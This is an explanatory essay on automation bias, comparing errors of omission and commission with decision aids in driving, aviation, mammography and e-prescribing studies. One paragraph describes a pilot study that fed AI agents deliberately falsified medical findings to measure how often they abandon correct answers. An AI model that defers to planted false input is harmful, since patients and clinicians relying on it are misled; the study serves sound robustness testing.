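# Are errors of omission and commission with decision aids one over-reliance problem?

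## What are errors of omission and commission with a decision aid?

A decision aid is a system that alerts a person to a situation, or recommends a judgement or an action, but leaves the decision to that person. Examples include warning lights in cars, collision alarms in cockpits, navigation apps and software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. Decision aids can lead their users to make two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to respond to a problem because the aid did not flag it, even though other available information showed the problem. An error of commission is following an aid's wrong alarm or wrong advice even though other available information contradicted it, whether or not the person checked that information. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues introduced these terms to human factors research (the study of how people work with machines) in the 1990s.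 Both errors are usually grouped under the term automation bias.

A driver with a navigation app can make both errors on one trip. The driver makes an omission error by staying on the motorway when the app fails to announce an exit, despite passing the road sign for it. The driver makes a commission error by following the app's direction to turn left into a one-way street against the traffic, despite a no-entry sign at the corner. Both definitions require that the driver could have read the sign. If a lorry had hidden the exit sign, the driver would have had no way to know about the exit without the app, so missing it would not have been an omission error.

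### Alerting and recommending

A decision aid can alert people to something, such as a hot engine, a nearby car or a patch of an image that deserves a look. It can also recommend a judgement or an action, such as a diagnosis or a left turn. Many aids do both. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on five studies, describes a simplified flying task in which an "Automated Monitoring Aid" in one corner of the screen announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told participants what to do about them.

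Computer-aided detection (CAD) of breast cancer is designed only as an alerting aid. The software places marks, or prompts, on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. A trained reader then decides whether the marked areas look malignant and whether to recall the patient for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, suspected that some readers noticed an abnormality, saw that the software had not marked it, and took the missing mark as a reason not to recall the patient. Those readers would have been using a detection tool for diagnosis. This is a conjecture, because the experiment recorded the readers' decisions but not their reasoning. If it is correct, the function of an aid depends partly on the person using it.

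### The aid's errors and the user's errors

Decision aids also make errors. An aid can miss a problem by staying silent, or raise a false alarm when there is no problem. An aid that makes recommendations can also give a wrong recommendation, where it detects a real problem but names the wrong cause or remedy.

The aid's errors are easily confused with the user's because the same words describe both. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter for radiologists by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, defines them separately. The software misses a cancer when it doesn't mark the cancer's location, and the reader misses a cancer by not recalling the patient. On a healthy patient, any mark counts as a false alarm by the software, whereas the reader gives a false alarm only by recalling her. The software therefore has many more chances than the reader to give a false alarm. In one evaluation it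 placed an average of 2.06 marks per patient, many of them false, and readers have to dismiss most such marks for screening to work.

An error by the aid thus only gives the user an opportunity to make one. Skitka built twelve such opportunities into the flying task. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Participants knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always correct. Anyone who checked the instruments could respond correctly to all twelve events.

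### The comparison with people who have no aid

A driver who misses an exit when the navigation app is silent may have missed it for reasons unrelated to the app, and watching one driver can't show whether the app was the cause. Researchers can instead compare error rates. The aid causes errors to the extent that people with the aid make them more often than people without it, on the same events. Alberdi and colleagues use this comparison in their handbook chapter to define automation bias as the situation in which a person makes more errors with a computerised device than without it.

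Skitka ran the comparison for omission errors with 80 students, half of whom had the monitoring aid. All of them used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and reset gauges that strayed into the red. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Almost all of the aided group's misses were therefore due to having the aid, not to the difficulty of the task or general inattention.

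The aided students still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. An aid can cause errors when it fails and prevent a larger number when it works, so knowing that an aid causes omission errors is not enough to decide whether to switch it off.

The mammography experiment shows what can go wrong without an unaided group. Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 readers the images of 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer, and chose the cases so that the software had failed on 20 of the 30 cancers. The readers recalled surprisingly few of the patients with cancer. The software's silence might have misled them, or the cases might simply have been hard for software and people alike. To find out, the researchers showed the same images without prompts to 19 other readers, who did better but still missed many cancers. Both explanations were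 partly right. (The second group was an afterthought, so there was no random assignment of readers to groups, and some of the difference could lie in who the readers were.)

They also asked six senior readers to look again at the 30 cancers, this time knowing where each one was. From their answers, the researchers concluded that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray. A reader who failed to recall a patient whose X-ray showed no sign of the cancer did not make an omission error, whatever the software did, because no other available information showed the problem. When the researchers stopped counting those six as cancers, the difference between the two groups shrank but did not disappear.

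Researchers can compare commission errors with and without an aid, as they do for omissions, if they count wrong acts rather than instances of following the aid. Skitka calls commission errors "only logically possible" where there is an aid, and reports no unaided rate for them. In one sense this is correct, since nobody can follow a directive that nobody gave. But the same wrong act can occur without an aid. Drivers without an app sometimes turn the wrong way into one-way streets, and readers without software sometimes recall healthy patients. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) made such a comparison. It went back to the written reports of 50 readers who had each examined the same mammograms once with prompts and once without, and found that a false prompt made readers more likely to classify a harmless feature as cancer. Only the increase over the unprompted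 readings can be attributed to the aid.

A different baseline is the user's own earlier answer. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, used it in a small pilot where the users were AI agents, language models able to call other software, and not people. Each agent looked at a medical image, answered a yes-or-no question about it, and then received a finding that was false by construction. Their commission-error rate is a conditional probability:

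rate = P(final answer wrong | first answer correct, and the finding contradicts the truth)

The condition removes every case that the agent would have got wrong on its own, but not cases where its answer would have changed on a second look even without a false finding. This is a serious worry with human readers. When Alberdi and colleagues (2004) compared prompted and unprompted readings of the same case by the same reader, about 28 percent of the recall decisions differed, and they could not rule out chance as the reason. A before-and-after design needs an unaided second look for the same reason that a two-group design needs an unaided group.

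### Two ways to sort the errors

The driver's two mistakes differ in both what the app did and what the driver did. The driver did nothing at the exit, where the app was silent, but followed the app's instruction at the one-way street. Other cases combine these features differently, and the table classifies errors by what the aid does and what the user wrongly does.

| | The user wrongly does nothing | The user wrongly acts |
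|---|---|---|
| **The aid is silent** | The app does not announce the exit, and the driver stays on the motorway. | The blind-spot light stays dark, and the driver changes lane into another car. |
| **The aid gives an alarm, a mark or advice** | An AI tool reports "normal" for a diseased patient, and the doctor sends the patient home. CAD software marks the wrong part of a mammogram, and the reader misses the cancer elsewhere. | The app directs the driver into a one-way street, and the driver turns. An aid gives a wrong diagnosis, and the doctor gives the wrong treatment in place of the right one. |

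Sorting by the aid's behaviour makes the top row omission and the bottom row commission, while sorting by the user's action makes the left column omission and the right column commission. Both methods classify the missed exit and the one-way street the same way, but they classify the lane change and the "normal" report differently.

When a tool wrongly reports "normal" and the doctor accepts the report, the error is a commission if classified by the doctor's response to the aid, since the doctor accepted a false statement, but an omission if classified by what the doctor failed to do, which was treat the disease. Roy and colleagues use the first approach, so they count a commission error when an agent gives up a correct "yes, there is disease" after a false denial. A hospital that classified errors by outcome would record the same event as a missed disease.

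The mark on the wrong part of the mammogram is harder to classify, because its place in the table depends on whether one counts patients or locations. If one counts patients, the software gave an output and the reader failed to act, so the case belongs in the bottom row. If one counts locations, the software gave no output where the tumour lies, so the case belongs with the missed exit. The 2004 mammography experiment treats a mark in the wrong place as one of two ways the software can miss a cancer (the other is to place no mark) and interprets the readers' resulting failures as omissions.

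Scoring decisions by patient can even hide errors. In their 2008 paper, Alberdi and colleagues looked at 45 patients whose cancers were not obvious and found that about 13.5 percent of the decisions to recall them were based on some feature other than the cancer. These decisions count as correct when scored by patient, even though the reader overlooked a tumour and suspected healthy tissue. There were 196 such recalls with prompts and 196 without, so the totals give no reason to attribute these recalls to the software, though it may have changed which patients were recalled for the wrong feature.

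A wrong diagnosis that displaces the right treatment belongs in the bottom row but spans both columns. One of Skitka's written scenarios has the same structure. After a loud bang, the flight computer indicates that engine 1 is on fire and recommends shutting it down, while the gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. A pilot who follows the computer shuts down the good engine and leaves the failing one running. This is a single commission error if we classify errors by the aid's behaviour, but both a commission and an omission if we classify them by the pilot's action, even though the pilot made only one decision.

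The early experiments gave little occasion to notice any of this. In the flying task, the error that went with the aid's silence was to do nothing, and the error that went with its wrong directives was to press a button. Any difference between the two error rates could therefore come from the contrast between silence and advice, or equally from the contrast between inaction and action. Skitka saw the difficulty, and wrote further scenarios in which the computer found nothing wrong while the gauges showed an overheating engine or reactor. (Omission bias, a preference for harm through inaction over harm through action, is a different idea despite its name, and those scenarios gave some evidence of a leaning the other way, towards action.)

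It is useful to sort errors both by what the user does and by what the aid does. The user's action determines the harm, since an untreated cancer and a needless biopsy injure different people in different ways. The aid's behaviour is a better guide to the cause, because a person has to look for problems without a cue when the aid is silent, but has a specific claim to check when it gives wrong advice. The standard definitions sort errors by the aid's behaviour, so a doctor who accepts a false "normal" from the aid has made a commission error.

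Omission and commission errors can still be hard to tell apart. In Skitka's reactor scenario, the gauges show that the core is overheating, but the computer has given no alarm. An operator who did nothing would be making an omission error. But the operator asks the computer to check again, and it replies that all systems are fine. Doing nothing is now a commission error, though the reactor, the gauges and the fault in the computer have not changed. The second check also added no independent evidence, because it relied on the aid that had already failed. A mammogram that the software returns without marks is just as ambiguous, because one reader may take it as the absence of an alarm and another as a report that the patient is healthy.

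## What does it mean to call them one over-reliance problem?

Researchers commonly say that both errors happen because the user depends too much on the aid. This explanation goes back to 1996, when Mosier and Skitka attributed both omission and commission errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement" for vigilant information seeking. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, which in this case means using the aid's output in place of one's own search. On this account, the driver's mistakes at the exit and at the one-way street have the same cause, because both times the driver listened to the app instead of reading the signs.

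A year later, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people and automation can go wrong together. They used "disuse" for neglecting automation, "abuse" for automating a job without regard to the effect on the people who have to work with it, and "misuse" for over-reliance, which they said could lead to monitoring failures or decision biases. Missing an unannounced event looks like a monitoring failure, and following a wrong directive looks like a biased decision, so both errors fit under misuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) were among those who took up the vocabulary, writing in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that operators often under-use automated aids and often overly rely on them.

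Mosier and Skitka offered an explanation, while Parasuraman and Riley offered a classification, which can be right even if the explanation is wrong. Later writers have nonetheless combined the two ideas. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) quote a definition of automation bias by Mosier and colleagues that includes both omission and commission errors. They then call misuse the central concern, equate it with over-reliance, and describe over-reliance partly as a tendency to become complacent.

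### Three proposed causes

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey listed three reasons why people might take this shortcut, citing Dzindolet and colleagues. People may want to save mental effort, they may believe the aid has superior ability, and they may feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a machine. Skitka's experiment comparing students with and without a monitoring aid gives some evidence on each.

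In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid rated the task as just as difficult as the others did, reported trying just as hard, and were no better at keeping their symbol on the moving target. If people use an aid as a shortcut, it should make the job feel easier, because reading one message takes less effort than scanning four gauges and a map. But the results count only weakly against the idea that people use the aid to save effort, because Skitka asked whether students had tried to track better and respond faster, not how hard they had tried to check the aid.

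On average, the students underestimated the aid's accuracy. It was 94 percent accurate, both in announcing events and in giving directives, but they put these figures at about 81 and 82 percent. They knew that the instruments were always right, so a student who followed the aid when a gauge contradicted it was not acting on a stated belief that the aid was more reliable. But people can know something when they answer a questionnaire and still fail to use it during a flight.

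The students' individual estimates are harder to interpret. Skitka calls the picture "somewhat contradictory" because she takes it to show that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. However, her table gives negative correlations between errors and the share of events on which students thought the aid had failed. Taken at face value, these mean that students who thought the aid least reliable made the fewest errors. That would be unsurprising, since a student who notices that the aid has failed is likely to avoid the error.

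The idea about responsibility comes from research on social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group than alone. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as they did when working alone. People may also make less effort with an aid if they treat it as another member of the group. Students who agreed that the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. The belief that the aid had made their responses more accurate correlated with these errors at 0.44 and 0.59. These figures are substantial for a group of 39, but the students answered the questions after the flights, so those who had followed the aid most closely may just have been describing what they had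 done.

In a second experiment, Skitka had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for watching the instruments. She found no significant difference in errors of omission or commission. If shared responsibility causes these errors, pairs should have made more of them, unless having a second person watch prevented about as many errors as reduced effort caused.

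Any of these three reasons could explain either error, so the account doesn't yet show that both errors have the same cause. A student might miss unannounced events because they are saving effort, but follow wrong directives out of respect for the computer.

### Three things the claim can mean

Calling omission and commission errors "one over-reliance problem" may mean that both belong to one *category* of misuse. If over-reliance means depending on an aid more than is justified by its accuracy, the stakes, and the time and effort checking takes, and people did so in both cases, then both errors are over-reliance. (An error alone doesn't establish this, because someone who checks exactly as often as is worthwhile will still sometimes make mistakes.) Because this classification rests only on a definition, no experiment on mental processes could refute it, but we also can't infer causes or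 remedies from it. For example, speeding and illegal parking are both traffic offences, but speed cameras don't reduce illegal parking.

The claim may instead be that one psychological *cause* produces both errors. This needs evidence about the process, such as records of which instruments people looked at before they went wrong, and experiments that test how a change affects both errors. If the cause is a failure to look at the instruments, then anything that makes people look at them more should reduce omissions and commissions together. A change that reduced only one error would count against a shared cause, provided that the change affected the supposed cause and that the other error was common enough to fall. A change that reduced both would give only modest support, since two different processes can respond to the same change, as memory and reaction time both improve after a good night's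 sleep.

Finally, the claim may be that a single *disposition* makes the same people prone to both errors. The test is whether people who make more omission errors than others also make more commission errors.

Skitka's figures might seem to supply such a correlation, since both errors went with off-loading responsibility. But two things that correlate with a third need not correlate with each other. If their correlations with the third are a and b, the correlation between them can lie anywhere from

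ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) to ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

For a = 0.44 and b = 0.66, the limits are about −0.38 and 0.97. The results are therefore consistent with both a strong tendency for the same students to make both errors and a moderate tendency for different students to make them. We would need the direct correlation between the two error counts to tell these apart.

A shared cause and a shared disposition are also separate claims. If nearly everyone took the same shortcut to the same degree, the errors would have one cause, but people would differ mostly by chance and the correlation between the two errors would be close to zero. Short tests also weaken the observed correlation. Skitka's six opportunities for each error give only a rough measure of a person. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.5, where 1 means no random error. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about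 0.3, which in a group of 39 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Conversely, the two kinds of error could be correlated without over-reliance causing both. A tired student, or one who reads gauges badly, will probably do worse on both kinds of event, and might do just as badly without an aid. To attribute the correlation to over-reliance, a researcher would have to show that it remains after controlling for how well each person performs unaided.

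### From a shared description to a shared cause

The argument for a single cause can be set out in five steps:

1. A person who makes an omission error has used the aid's silence as a substitute for looking for problems.
2. A person who makes a commission error has used the aid's advice as a substitute for looking for information that contradicts it.
3. So in both cases the person has used the aid's output as a substitute for their own search.
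4. The same psychological process leads people to make this substitution in both cases.
5. So omission and commission errors have one cause.

Step 3 only combines Steps 1 and 2 into a description that fits both errors. Step 4 makes a new claim about what causes the errors, which the first three steps don't support. Two patients can both be short of breath, one from asthma and the other from anaemia, and an inhaler will help only the one with asthma.

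The phrase "heuristic replacement" makes this step easy to miss, because "replacement" describes what people do while "heuristic" suggests why they do it. The definition that Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach quote goes further, since it makes automation bias a tendency that "results in errors" of both kinds. Under that definition, calling an error automation bias already gives it a cause. If the only evidence for the tendency is the errors themselves, the explanation is circular. The definition in Alberdi and colleagues' handbook chapter, more errors with a device than without it, avoids this problem because it leaves the cause open.

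The descriptions in the first two steps are also open to question. Skitka pointed out that people could follow wrong advice because they don't check the gauges, or because they check them but discount the readings. She argued that if people don't check, commission errors resemble omission errors, and both are at root failures of vigilance. If people check but discount the readings, the psychology of commission errors is "fundamentally different", and step 2 is false. Based on her written scenarios, she favoured the explanation that people don't check. Parasuraman and Manzey's attentional model allows for a third possibility, that people look at the right gauge without taking in what it shows.

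Skitka thought it was clear that omissions happen because people leave the watching to the aid and become less vigilant. Her comparison of the two groups shows that the aid caused most of the missed events, but not how. Students with the aid also had an extra part of the screen to read, and some may have missed a gauge because they were busy with a message about something else. For those students, the problem would have been distraction, and step 1 would be false. The two groups' similar ratings of difficulty give some reason to doubt this explanation but don't rule it out.

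### How current writers use the terms

Writers on AI have inherited this vocabulary but don't agree on what it covers. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, say that researchers often describe over-reliance as errors of commission. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) calls errors of commission "overcompliance" and mentions overreliance separately, presumably to mean errors of omission. So "over-reliance" can refer to either kind of error, depending on the text.

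Ibrahim and colleagues also define over-reliance more widely, to include delegating to a system when one shouldn't. A driver who relies on an app to watch for exits has arguably done that. They used a similarly wide definition to count cases of over-reliance among 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database. Three language models labelled each report by whether people had relied on an AI system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation", and a report counted only if all three agreed. Poor supervision can lead to omissions and uncritical evaluation to commissions, so the count covers both errors. It can show whether reports of over-reliance have become more common, but not whether the two errors rise and fall together.

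Company documents extend the term further. *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, quotes guidance that defines over-reliance as accepting "incorrect or incomplete" outputs. Accepting incomplete outputs is close to an error of omission, as when a doctor accepts an AI-generated list of drug interactions that leaves out the dangerous one. The study's category of "overreliance and unsafe use" also includes a warning from Palantir that people supervising self-driving vehicles cannot be ready to intervene after long periods of inactivity, and a rule from SAP that AI systems should not encourage their users' affection. These can be listed together without a shared psychological cause, and it would be hard to find one.

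Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires that overseers be able to remain aware of "automation bias", a possible tendency to rely automatically or over-rely on a system's output. This clearly covers commission errors. Whether it covers omissions depends on what counts as output. A report that reads "normal" is an output, but it is less obvious that an alarm's silence is one. The article doesn't specify what causes this tendency, so the requirement doesn't depend on omission and commission errors having the same cause.

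### What a count of commission errors can show

Some researchers define automation bias by both errors but measure only one. For example, in an experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted how often pathology experts abandoned a correct judgement after receiving wrong AI advice, and found a rate of about 7 percent. They followed a proposal by Goddard and colleagues, who reviewed the medical literature in 2012. Rosbach and colleagues favour this measure because it helps to separate automation bias from other distortions of judgement. But the AI in their experiment gave an estimate for every image, so participants could not make an omission error of the kind that Mosier and Skitka described.

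Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach used a similar arrangement in their hiring experiment, where software gave each applicant a score that participants could change. When asked, about 60 percent of the participants who had seen ethnically biased scores did not report noticing the bias. One could call this an omission error, since they missed a problem that the software didn't flag. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach discuss it in terms of commission errors, since the problem lay in the scores themselves. Either way, the experiment did not test what people do when an aid gives no output.

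Researchers measure the commission rate on occasions when the aid gives wrong advice and the omission rate on occasions when it gives no advice, so one rate puts no limit on the other. If the commission rate is 7 percent, the omission rate could be zero or 90 percent. To infer anything about omissions from commissions, a researcher would have to assume that the two errors share a cause or that the same people make both, which are the claims that need testing.

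The same gap affects the evaluation of remedies. Suppose a hospital persuades its radiologists to examine each of the software's marks more critically, and they accept half as many false marks. If this leaves them less time to search the unmarked tissue, they may also miss more of the cancers that the software missed. A hospital that counted only commission errors would consider the change a success.

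## How often does each error occur when both are tested?

The most useful experiments are the few in which the same people could make both errors, because researchers can't infer the rate of one error from the rate of the other. The participants were pilots, university students doing a simulated flying task, medical students writing prescriptions, and professional readers of mammograms. In every experiment that also tested people without an aid, people with the faulty aid made more omission errors. The results for commission errors range from almost everyone making one to the aid having no measurable effect.

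### Pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind in 1998. Pilots flew simulated trips in a "glass cockpit", where computer screens replace most of the dials. They made omission errors about 55 percent of the time when the automation failed without an alert.

The test for commission errors was a false fire warning. Aviation Today, a trade publication, reported in 2000 that the pilots were reminded beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. When the alerting system signaled a fire, virtually all of them shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that a message from this system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

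Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that would be expected with the event but had been absent. We can't tell from these memories alone whether the pilots misread the instruments at the time or filled in the missing cues later.

False memories make commission errors hard to count outside a laboratory. In a simulator, researchers know what was on the screens. After a real incident, an investigator may have to rely on what the pilot recalls. A pilot who falsely remembers a second sign of fire will report that the instruments confirmed the warning, so counts based on interviews will tend to be too low.

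A rate close to 100 percent from a single event is hard to generalise. All the pilots received the same warning, about an emergency in which delay can be dangerous, and there was no group without automation, so we don't know how often pilots would make the same mistake unaided. Aviation Today mentions a separate study in which 75 percent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists. If those shutdowns were mistakes, as the article implies, automation tripled the error rate, but a quarter of pilots made the mistake without it.

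### Students, prescribers and mammogram readers

In Skitka's comparison of students with and without a monitoring aid, which she published with Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, the omission rates given earlier come to 41 percent with the aid and 3 percent without. The students with the aid also followed, on average, 65 percent of its six wrong directives. As Skitka reports, only one of the 39 students in this analysis followed none of the wrong directives, while nine followed all six. (Her discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 percent, but the averages imply 59 percent.)

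In her second experiment, students flew alone or in pairs, again with six chances for each error. They made omission errors 31 percent of the time and commission errors 54 percent of the time. Some students had extra training. Those with the usual instructions followed 64 percent of the wrong directives, almost the same as in the first experiment.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed medicines for nine invented patients, and one medicine on every patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software worked correctly for three of the patients and was switched off for three others. For the remaining three it failed in both ways, giving no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one. Students could look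 up any medicine in a drug reference and were told to believe the reference if it conflicted with the software.

A student made an omission error by missing the dangerous medicine, and a commission error by leaving out the safe medicine because of the false alert. With the faulty software, students made omission errors for 78 percent of patients and commission errors for 64 percent. Without software, they missed 49 percent of the dangerous medicines and left out 7 percent of the safe ones used for comparison. Students also overrode about 8 percent of the software's correct alerts, so they were not simply obeying it.

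The 2004 mammography experiment by Alberdi and colleagues showed a very different pattern. On nine cancers that the software had not marked, readers with the software failed to recall the patient 79 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for readers without it. On eleven cancers where it had marked only the wrong place, the figures were 47 and 34 percent. But there was no sign of a commission effect on twelve healthy patients with false marks, since readers with the software wrongly recalled 8 percent and readers without it 13 percent.

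Alberdi and colleagues chose the cases so that false marks would be about as common as the readers were used to, but studying false marks was not their aim. The technology is also old: the software, R2 ImageChecker, analysed digitised film, and the readers saw its marks on a paper printout. The experiment is still useful for comparing how readers respond to the absence of a mark and to a false mark, but it is a poor guide to error rates with current AI tools.

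In their 2008 paper, Alberdi and colleagues also counted how often readers rated individual features of the images as suspicious, meaning at least 3 on a five-point scale, a rating likely to lead to a recall. When the software had failed to mark a cancer correctly, readers rated it as suspicious 3.7 percentage points less often with the software than without it. When the software had marked a harmless area, they rated it as suspicious 4.9 points more often with the software.

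By this count, missing marks and false marks had effects of about the same size. Counting every area that readers noted, however low their suspicion, makes the effect of false marks much larger, at 12.3 points. But that count includes areas that readers rated as probably harmless. In those cases the reader looked at the mark and rejected it, which is how readers are supposed to use the software.

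| Experiment | Participants and task | Chances for each person | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1998 | Pilots, simulated flights | One false fire warning, and several unannounced failures | 55%; no unaided group | Virtually all; no unaided group |
| Skitka, first experiment | 80 students, half with an aid, simulated flying task | 6 of each | 41% with aid, 3% without | 65% with aid; no unaided rate |
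| Skitka, second experiment | 144 students, alone or in pairs, same task | 6 of each | 31%; no unaided group | 54%; no unaided group |
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | 39 mammogram readers, 20 with software | 9 unmarked cancers, 11 cancers marked in the wrong place, 12 healthy patients with false marks | Unmarked: 79% with aid, 54% without. Wrong place: 47% with aid, 34% without | 8% with aid, 13% without |
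| Alberdi and colleagues, 2008 | 50 mammogram readers, each with and without software | 34 cancer features without a correct mark, and the false marks on 45 mammograms | 3.7 points higher with aid | 4.9 points higher with aid |
| Lyell and colleagues, 2017 | 120 medical students, each with and without software, prescribing | 3 of each | 78% with faulty aid, 49% without | 64% with faulty aid, 7% without |

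### Errors people would have made anyway

Lyell and colleagues report that students made more omission than commission errors with the faulty software, by 13.5 percentage points, but the difference was statistically significant only when the task was interrupted. Even without software, students missed many dangerous medicines because these are hard to spot, but they rarely left out a safe medicine without a warning. Relative to these unaided rates, the faulty software increased commission errors more than omission errors, by 56.9 points compared with 28.7.

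Subtraction has a flaw of its own. Students without software missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines, so the software's silence could mislead them only about the other half. A false alert had far more room to do damage, because unaided students made the right decision about the safe medicine 93 percent of the time. We can allow for this by asking what share of the decisions that would have been right became wrong:

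share = (error rate with the faulty aid − error rate without an aid) / (1 − error rate without an aid)

This is about 56 percent for omissions (0.287 / 0.509) and about 61 percent for commissions (0.569 / 0.926). The calculation assumes that the faulty software never led a student to a right decision that the student would otherwise have missed. So in the same data, depending on the measure, omissions are more common, the effect on commissions is twice as large, or the two effects are nearly equal.

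A hospital needs the plain rate to estimate how many dangerous prescriptions to expect when the software fails, and the difference to estimate how many of those the software caused. The share is the best guide to how strongly a missing or false alert sways someone who would otherwise have been right, so it is the most relevant to whether the two errors have a common cause. However, two nearly equal shares don't establish that they do.

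The 2004 mammography results need a different correction. Readers with the software recalled fewer patients of every kind. They recalled 81 percent of patients whose cancers the software had marked correctly, while readers without it recalled 90 percent of those patients. The researchers had not assigned readers to groups at random, so the group with the software may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. That reluctance would exaggerate the omission effect and could hide a commission effect.

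One way to check is to compare patients within each group. Readers with the software recalled 8 percent of the healthy patients with false marks and 6 percent of those without marks, a gap of 2 points. Readers who saw no marks recalled 13 and 12 percent of the same patients, a gap of 1 point. That leaves about 1 point attributable to the false marks. The same comparison between unmarked and correctly marked cancers gives a gap of 60 points with the software and 44 without it, which leaves 16 points attributable to the missing marks. The omission effect is therefore smaller but still present, and there is still almost no commission effect.

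### Why the rates can't be ranked across studies

The table doesn't show that pilots are more prone to commission errors than mammogram readers, or that medical students are more prone to omission errors than pilots, because the participants had to deal with very different events. In Skitka's task, a gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds if nobody responded, and the students were busy tracking a target. The medical students had time to consult a reference that would settle the matter. The mammogram readers could look for as long as they liked, but had no reference to confirm whether a faint shadow was cancer.

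Comparing the two errors within one experiment removes some of these differences. Skitka matched her events closely, since each set of six had two events on the map, two on a single gauge and two on several gauges at once. But wrong directives were easier to check, because they indicated which instrument to look at, while catching an unannounced event required watching the map and all four gauges. Students still made more errors after wrong directives, so the difficulty of checking can't fully explain how often each error occurred.

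The prescribing experiment gives similar evidence. Students had to consider every medicine on the list to find a danger the software had not flagged, but only one medicine to check an alert. If searching caused the omissions, students should have missed more on longer lists. Yet those with the faulty software missed 79 percent of the dangerous medicines on lists of three and 75 percent on lists of eight. Lyell and colleagues warn that the longer lists may not have been much harder, because students without software missed about as many on the longer lists as on the shorter ones.

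The experiments also differ in which error was an action and which was an inaction. In the flying task, omission errors were inactions and commission errors were actions. The prescribing task reversed this, since an omission error meant prescribing a dangerous medicine and a commission error meant leaving out a safe one. Wrong actions were therefore more common than wrong inactions in both experiments, at 65 against 41 percent for the flying students and 78 against 64 percent for the prescribers. A reader might infer that people tend to act, whatever the aid does.

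The unaided rates count against this. Medical students prescribed many dangerous medicines even without software, as expected when the task is to prescribe what is on a list. Wrong advice added more errors than silence did in both experiments. In prescribing, it added 57 points, against 29 for silence. In flying, it added perhaps 65 points against 38, if we assume that unaided students would hardly ever have pressed a button for a gauge in its normal range. Since wrong advice led to action in one task and inaction in the other, a general preference for action can't explain both results.

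The 2004 mammography experiment does not fit this pattern, and expectations may be part of the reason. Its readers knew from an earlier trial that the software found most cancers but placed many false marks, so they routinely dismissed marks. The absence of marks was rarer and seemed more informative. For a pilot, by contrast, a fire warning is unusual.

People's expectations also depend on whether they notice the aid's failures. In the 2004 experiment, the software missed a far larger proportion of the cancers than it had in the readers' earlier trial. Ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four thought the proportion was the same, and five thought the marks had been more useful than in the earlier trial. Skitka's students, by contrast, tended to overestimate the aid's failures. An average over six failures combines the first, which may surprise people, with later ones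 that some people have learned to expect.

Finally, the number of errors in ordinary use depends on how often the aid fails in each way, as well as on the error rate for each opportunity. The mammography software found around 90 percent of cancers in earlier evaluations and placed about two marks on each patient's images. Suppose it screens 10,000 women, 80 of whom have cancer. It would miss about 8 cancers and place roughly 20,000 false marks. If the absence of a mark raised the chance of a missed cancer by 25 percentage points, as with the unmarked cancers in 2004, readers would overlook 2 more cancers. If each false mark raised the chance of a false suspicion by only 0.1 percentage points, there would be about 20 more false suspicions.

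In this example commission errors would be ten times as common as omission errors, although any single failure by the software would be far more likely to cause an omission. (An overlooked cancer is also much worse than a false suspicion, so the more common error isn't necessarily the more harmful one.)

### Silence and visible absence

A navigation app can fail to help a driver in two ways. The screen may go black, in which case the driver knows to start reading the road signs. Or the app may keep displaying the map but give no instruction as the exit approaches, which misleadingly suggests that the driver should drive on and can stop looking for the exit.

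Christopher Wickens and colleagues compared missing advice with wrong advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). Participants diagnosed problems in a simulated process-control system. Some worked without an aid, while others had one that was always right for several trials. The aid made their diagnoses faster and more accurate and reduced their workload. It then failed for the first time, without warning, giving one group no advice and another group wrong advice.

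Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who lost the aid took longer to reach a diagnosis, but their accuracy fell only modestly. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of missing advice to complacency and that of wrong advice to automation bias. They conclude that wrong advice is the more serious problem.

This conclusion may not apply when an aid's silence is misleading. People who take longer but still mostly manage without the aid are behaving as if they know it has failed and the work is now theirs. If participants could tell that the aid had gone, the experiment compared wrong advice with a visible breakdown, and it probably understates the harm from an aid that appears to be working but misses a problem. If the missing advice looked like a sign that all was well, the results are much more comparable to omission errors in other experiments.

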